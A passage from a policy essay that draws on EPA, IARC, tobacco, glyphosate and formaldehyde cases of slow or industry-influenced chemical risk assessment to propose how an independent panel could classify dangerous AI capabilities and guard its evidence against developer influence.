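The treatment of trade secrets in American chemical law is a more promising example. A company can ask the EPA to keep information confidential, but the protection expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before the protection expires. The first claims began to expire only in June 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

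A low AI category could expire in the same way unless the developer, who benefits from it, supplied new tests. For a high category, light duties such as monitoring could continue after a missed date, but a ban on general access would lapse unless the panel confirmed the category. This would limit the damage from a slow panel, whether the category was too low or too high. The main drawback would be repeated testing, which could be a heavy burden for a small developer if categories expired every few months.

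### Priority lists

A priority list is easy to make, but it doesn't give an agency more capacity. In 2007 the EPA's air pollution office asked IRIS to speed up 28 assessments that the office needed for its rules. Four years later, 17 were still in progress and 3 were on hold. In December 2024 the EPA gave five more chemicals high priority under TSCA. It should have published final plans for evaluating them within six months, but by the end of June 2026 it had issued a draft plan for only one.

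Setting priorities can itself cause delay. The EPA's leaders stopped IRIS from releasing documents for nearly six months in 2018 while they reconsidered which assessments to do. They then cut the number of assessments from 22 to 13, according to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2020). The report also found that most of the assessments in progress were late.

A list should work better for AI because a few companies make the most capable models and only a few capabilities could cause very severe harm. The panel could start with cases where a new category would change a developer's duties the most, such as a move from "possible" to "probable". It should also leave some time for dangers that nobody had listed.

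### Standing panels

IARC and many other bodies assemble a new group of experts for each review. At IRIS, a small panel or an exchange of letters usually took a few months. Large panels, which met several times and had to reach consensus, could take more than a year.

The EPA has a standing committee of scientists for its TSCA evaluations and scheduled it to review documents on five chemicals at one meeting in August 2026. But standing committees can be slow too. The EPA published a draft on D4, a chemical used to make silicones, in September 2025, and the committee's final report came out nine months later.

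A standing AI panel could arrange its members' security clearances and check their financial interests before a model arrived. Twenty experts working a quarter of their time would amount to five full-time posts. At $300,000 a post (an invented figure), the panel would cost $1.5 million a year, less than the single laboratory trial with novices. A greater concern than cost is that members might become reluctant to overturn their earlier decisions. Fixed terms and a separate group to hear appeals would help.

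### Reassessment on a fixed cycle

In 2009 the EPA announced a project to update IRIS values more than ten years old, but two years later it had made little progress. A fixed review cycle works only if an organisation sets aside staff for it.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on a much shorter cycle, every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so the evidence could be about seven months old just before the next report. At the rate of progress the United Nations panel cited, the newest systems could by then handle software tasks two to three times as long as the systems in the report could. At one release every ten weeks, two or three new models would also have appeared.

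A shorter cycle can lead teams to spend their time on frequent tests instead of on thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic found this when its policy required a full assessment after at most three months of improvements to a model, so it extended the limit to six months in October 2024. This is a good reason to combine a six-month cycle with quick checks at each release, and to do a full reassessment early only if those checks show a large change.

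For GPT-6 Astra, much of this could have happened between two releases. On 3 September the model would have inherited GPT-5.6 Sol's categories. OpenAI had announced two days earlier that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capabilities, so a standing panel could have assigned a higher provisional category within days. The panel would then have had about ten weeks to check the results with outside testers before GPT-6.2 Astra was released and inherited the category. The biological category would have stayed provisional much longer, because the only large laboratory trial so far took more than a year.

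## Industry influence on the evidence and on the classifiers

A panel that works quickly can still assign the wrong category if companies with a stake in the result have shaped its evidence. A company can influence which studies researchers do, how they write up the results, who sits on the panel, and whether the assessing body keeps its staff. Each of these has a documented example from the tobacco or chemical industry.

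### Tobacco and second-hand smoke

In 1998, IARC and its partners published an international study of lung cancer in non-smokers. People who breathed a spouse's or colleagues' smoke had about a 16% higher risk. Smoking itself raises the risk far more, but so many people breathed second-hand smoke that, by one estimate, it caused about 3,000 lung cancers a year in the United States and up to 2,500 in Europe.

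A company can cast doubt on a small increase like this without finding a mistake in the study. By the approximation used earlier for relative risks, a study needs more than 300 cases in each group before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a 16% increase. For a doubling of risk, about a dozen cases in the unexposed group and two dozen in the exposed group would be enough.

Philip Morris worked against the study for years because it feared new restrictions on smoking in Europe. A 1993 company memo listed delaying the study's progress or release as an aim, according to The Independent, which drew on documents gathered by two University of California researchers. Tobacco companies also had consultants seek confidential information from the scientists. Shortly before publication, a British newspaper ran a leaked account of the findings, which IARC and the World Health Organization called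 "false and misleading". The claims spread anyway, and British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements.

The industry also commissioned research. R.J. Reynolds, another tobacco company, helped design and run the 16 Cities Study, which compared people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* concludes that the study was meant to prevent rules on workplace smoking, and that no publication clearly disclosed the company's role.

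The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't. Suppose exposure averages 1 unit in offices that restrict smoking, 9 in offices that allow it and 6 at home (invented numbers). If half the offices restrict smoking, the workplace average is 5, so a company can report that people breathe less smoke at work than at home. That conclusion would mislead even if every measurement were accurate, because the people who would benefit from a new rule are breathing 9 units.

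In July 2000 a committee of experts reported in the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* that tobacco companies had tried to reduce the organisation's budgets and distort the results of important studies, often through scientists who hid their ties to the industry. Philip Morris said that it had probably been "too aggressive" in the past, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*. It denied that executives had met in 1988 to plan how to undermine the organisation.

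### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review which concluded that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to people. The listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Roundup's maker, Monsanto. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist suggested saving money on another paper by having company staff write it, while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

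The email became public in 2017 through a lawsuit, but the journal did nothing for eight years. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found the review was still among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate, and asked the journal on 25 July 2025 to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, said nobody had complained to him directly before their request. The journal investigated for a month and published its retraction notice online in November 2025.

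Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the article without credit as authors, and that its conclusion about cancer was based only on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had named Monsanto staff who gave "scientific support". Another email, quoted in The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), suggests that they did more. In it, a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors.

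In July 2026, 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse its retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, point out that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have seen them, and that regulators who did see them reached similar conclusions. They also cite an investigation by Williams's medical college, which found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. Ten of the 66 disclosed jobs, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate.

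The appeal's signatories are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg took no position on whether it does. But some of the support they cite is less independent than it sounds. The 2015 review by Greim and colleagues had a Monsanto employee among its authors, and Greim also signed the appeal. Williams himself was the first author of a 2016 review they cite. The appeal also doesn't resolve the main problem, that readers thought outsiders had written the retracted article.

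The EPA says it never relied on the article, but The New Lede reports that the agency cited it in an assessment. A panel can protect itself by tracing every conclusion back to the original experiments, so that a review of existing studies does not count as additional evidence, whoever wrote it.

### Formaldehyde from 1987 to 2024

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in wood glues, plastics and preservatives, and people also breathe it in from vehicle exhaust and wood smoke. The EPA classified it as a probable human carcinogen in 1987 and then took 37 years to complete a new IRIS assessment.

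Some of the delay had a good scientific reason. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found "recurring methodologic problems" in the new draft the EPA issued in 2010. The agency had a revised draft by 2017 but did not release it. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that a senior official in the agency's research office at the time was a chemical engineer who had worked against formaldehyde regulation for Koch Industries, whose subsidiary made the chemical.

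In 2022 the EPA finally published a draft assessment that placed formaldehyde in the agency's strongest cancer category, E&E News reported. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, sued over the peer review in 2023. A National Academies committee nevertheless found the draft's conclusions acceptable, and the EPA issued the final version in August 2024.

The assessment assumed that no dose of formaldehyde was free of cancer risk. In January 2025, during the last weeks of the Biden administration, the EPA relied largely on the assessment to find that 58 uses of the chemical contributed to an unreasonable risk.

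### The revision of December 2025

Most of the later dispute is about how to estimate the risk at low doses. In a linear model, the extra risk falls in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero. In a threshold model, there is no extra risk below a certain dose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that breathing 3 parts per million (ppm) of a chemical for a lifetime causes one extra cancer in every 1,000 people. Under a linear model, breathing 0.03 ppm causes one in every 100,000, or 1,000 extra cancers among 100 million people. If the chemical causes no cancer below a threshold of 0.3 ppm, there will be none. Hardly any study of people could detect a risk of one in 100,000, so scientists have to choose a model mostly from what they know about how the chemical causes cancer.

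EPA scientists had long used the linear model for chemicals that damage DNA, including formaldehyde. In December 2025 the agency instead proposed a threshold of 0.3 ppm, the level at which formaldehyde begins to irritate the eyes and airways. The EPA argued that preventing irritation would also prevent cancer. The proposal nearly doubled the short-term exposure the agency considered safe. The agency would drop its finding for 5 of the 58 uses and keep it for the other 53.

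The EPA said that this approach needed no further peer review because its science advisory committee on chemicals and other reviewers had recommended it. Lynn Bergeson, a chemicals lawyer, made a substantive argument for industry's side, writing that formaldehyde is so common that cancers of the upper throat should be much more frequent if the earlier estimate were right. Christopher Frey, who ran the EPA's research office under Biden, replied that the agency's own scientists had found that formaldehyde causes cancer through genetic mutations, a mechanism for which they knew of no safe dose. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports both arguments.

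Frey also said that the advisory committee was not unanimous, and that the EPA had never asked it for a full review of the IRIS assessment, a task that belonged to the National Academies. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, objected to the committee's membership. They said that some members had direct ties to the American Chemistry Council and that the opinions the EPA relied on closely matched the industry's arguments.

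Two of the officials responsible for the revision had also worked for the council. In 2022, when Lynn Dekleva was a senior director at the council, she urged the EPA to use a threshold. By 2025 she was deputy head of the EPA office that carried out the revision, and Nancy Beck ran that office and approved the change. Federal rules bar new officials from working on specific matters involving a former employer during their first year. The EPA told ProPublica that its ethics advisers had approved the two officials' work because formaldehyde has many manufacturers, so the revision did not concern one specific party. By this reasoning, the rule does not cover decisions that affect a whole industry.

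In March 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, released documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. They describe a three-day meeting in February 2023 between the EPA and formaldehyde producers, users and trade groups. *Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules* (Perkins, 2026) reports that the industry's case depended heavily on a few studies by Rory Conolly, which trade groups had funded. The EPA had repeatedly judged this work outdated or unreliable, and in 2024 it called the uncertainties in his model too large for risk assessment. The EPA's new formaldehyde threshold matched the level Conolly considered safe.

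Conolly answered that the EPA had not properly considered his 2023 update, and that dismissing research because industry paid for it was "a cop-out". He agreed with the new position but wondered how the agency had reached it.

Conolly is right that funding doesn't settle whether a threshold exists. The stronger criticism is procedural. The EPA overturned a conclusion that the National Academies had supported, then decided that the new one didn't need review. Thirteen State Attorneys General (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, while Iowa's Attorney General (2026) supported it. The thirteen also noted that the EPA had missed its January 2026 deadline for proposing a rule to control the risks it had already found.

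### The closure of IRIS

The EPA had kept IRIS apart from the offices that write regulations, to protect its science from industry pressure. ProPublica found that by October 2025, after a reorganisation, only 8 of the 55 scientists who had worked on recent IRIS assessments were still in their jobs. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council called for the EPA to "eliminate IRIS once and for all", according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

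David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, signed a memorandum on 27 April that handed toxicity assessment to the offices that write the rules. He told them to review how they had used IRIS assessments, and encouraged states and other outside users to do the same. The assessments stay online with a warning that they are not necessarily meant for setting regulatory limits. *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons in the memorandum.

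One was that IRIS scientists stacked cautious assumptions on top of each other. To set a limit, assessors often divide a dose that seemed harmless in a study by several safety factors, for example because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people more sensitive than others. In an invented example, three factors of 10 lower the limit 1,000-fold. If each true difference were threefold, a 27-fold reduction would have been enough, and the limit would be about 37 times stricter than necessary. Fotouhi wrote that such limits could fall far below naturally occurring levels.

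He also said that some assessments were old or left out relevant research, and that a general assessment may not suit a particular law. The complaint about age has some basis, since GAO reported in 2008 that more than half of the assessments might be out of date. NAM, a manufacturers' association, supported the closure and said that regulators had used IRIS to justify "overly burdensome" rules.

Maria Doa, a former EPA scientist now at the Environmental Defense Fund, told ProPublica that the agency was "adopting the industry's talking points". Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and the EPA, warned that companies could cite the memorandum to contest almost any rule or permit based on an IRIS figure. The EPA replied that nobody could ignore existing regulations and that any change would need public consultation. The National Academies criticised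 IRIS reviews more than a decade ago but later found "significant progress".

Fotouhi gave the example of ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment. IRIS had concluded in 2016 that the gas was a more potent carcinogen than scientists had believed. Fotouhi had been a lawyer for Medline, which uses the gas. The EPA said he had met all his ethics obligations.

His criticisms are reasons to reform IRIS, but most are poor reasons to close it. Closing the programme does not update old assessments, and Targ and colleagues note that the memorandum contained no replacement figures. Different EPA offices may now produce different figures for the same chemical. Assessors could answer the complaint about stacked assumptions by publishing their best estimate and each safety factor separately. Regulators could then choose how cautious to be.

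Bills to stop the EPA from using IRIS assessments never came to a vote, but the agency could end the programme by itself because Congress had never passed a law establishing it.

### Conflicts of interest at IARC

Companies similarly say that people who campaign or testify against industry have influenced IARC's panels. The best-known case involves Christopher Portier, who was working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund when he attended IARC's glyphosate meeting in 2015. Soon afterwards he became a paid consultant to lawyers for people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer. His later reanalysis of the glyphosate animal studies found many more tumours than industry reviewers had accepted.

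IARC had disclosed his job and admitted him only as an "invited specialist". The rules in its Preamble allow someone with a conflict of interest to attend in this role if the panel needs that person's knowledge. Invited specialists can join the discussion but can't draft the sections on cancer or take part in the evaluation. Critics reply that a respected scientist can sway a discussion without a vote, which is possible but would apply equally to an invited specialist from industry.

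Full members of an IARC working group must have no conflict of interest. Before IARC invites them, candidates must declare their jobs, consulting, investments, research funding, expert witness payments and public statements on the subject. IARC publishes the members' names and a summary of these interests about two months before the meeting so that outsiders can report omissions. Companies can send observers, but the observers are not allowed to lobby the members.

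These rules are fairly strict, but they depend on what people declare, and they can't cover a contract that a scientist signs after the meeting. A ban on paid work for either side in related lawsuits for two years afterwards would help with such contracts. The rules also apply only to the people at the meeting, not to those who produced the research, so a panel with no conflicts could still have relied on the ghostwritten review.

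### Who controls the evidence about AI

AI developers have more control over the evidence than Monsanto had. Independent scientists could buy Roundup and test it on animals, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. In the earlier examples, nearly all the evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI or from testers who needed its cooperation. A developer usually decides which outsiders to admit, how long they have and what they can publish. It may also pay them, which gives those who want another contract a reason to avoid annoying the developer.

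Selective publication can mislead even if every test is honest. Suppose that a model really does help novices with a dangerous task, and that a good trial has a 70% chance of detecting this. If a developer runs five independent trials, the chance that at least one finds nothing is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A developer that ran five trials could therefore usually find a reassuring one and publish only that. A panel that saw all five would probably see three or four that found the dangerous capability, and would reach the opposite conclusion. If developers had to register each trial before it began, the panel would know how many results to ask for.

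Developers can also be biased toward overstating danger. Reporting that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises its abilities and may persuade a government to restrict competitors. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the company's Critical level shows that developers sometimes publish alarming results, but a panel would still need to check them.

Companies also employ or fund many of the people who could do the checking. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

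Their most specific charge concerns the 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others that called for a high standard of evidence in AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name the companies.

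The authors should have named these ties, because readers could reasonably have judged the article differently. But the ties don't show that the argument is wrong, and the other 12 authors reached the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with similar ones from opponents of tobacco and climate regulation. The similarity is weak evidence of bad faith, since an honest sceptic would use many of the same words. A more informative test is whether someone who wants more evidence also supports measures that would produce it, as Bommasani's group did.

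### Remedies and their costs

The table matches each kind of influence with a remedy that a body classifying AI could use.

| What a developer could influence | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests take place | Public funding from a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the testers | Testers may know less about the model than its developer does |
| What readers learn | Registration of tests in advance, and a record of who designed, paid for and wrote each one | Some results are too dangerous to publish |
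| Who sits on the panel | Exclusion of people with recent financial ties to any side | Fewer qualified experts |
| Whether the body survives | A founding law, fixed funding and separation from the regulator | Assessments may fit the regulator's needs less well |

Even a levy of 0.05% on a company with $40 billion in revenue (an invented figure) would raise $20 million a year, enough for about ten laboratory trials like the one with novices. The money should go into a common fund, so that no company can stop paying a tester whose results it dislikes. But public money does not protect scientists from a hostile government, as those at IRIS found. With a founding law and a budget fixed for several years, opponents would at least have to win a vote.

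Independent funding is of little use if testers can't get access to the model. A law could require developers to give accredited testers enough time, the company's private test results and access to the model without its safeguards. The testers would publish their conclusions whether or not the developer agreed, as the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted. Giving more people access carries a security risk, because each of them could leak the model or be hacked. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers, as long as the developer couldn't change the model or limit the tests without telling the panel.

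Disclosure is the least burdensome option, but a vague disclosure can mislead. The acknowledgements of the 2000 review mentioned Monsanto, but readers still could not tell who had written the review. The European Environment Agency argues that users of contested research need to know how interest groups took part at every step. For an AI test, this would include disclosing any right the developer had to edit the report or prevent its publication.

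The hardest trade-off is between independence from industry and expertise. Suppose that 50 people in the world understand a dangerous capability well, and 80% of them have worked for an AI company or taken its money (invented numbers). Banning everyone with such a tie would leave 10 candidates for a panel of 20. If half of those 40 had ended their ties more than three years earlier, banning only people with more recent ties would leave 30 candidates. Scientists with older ties could serve if they disclosed them.

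The panel could use most of the remaining knowledge by adopting IARC's category of invited specialist. The developer's engineers could explain how they ran a test and answer questions, then leave before the members graded the evidence. The same limits should apply to people who work for a competitor, campaign for tighter rules or advise lawyers suing the company, since they may gain from a high category as the developer may gain from a low one.
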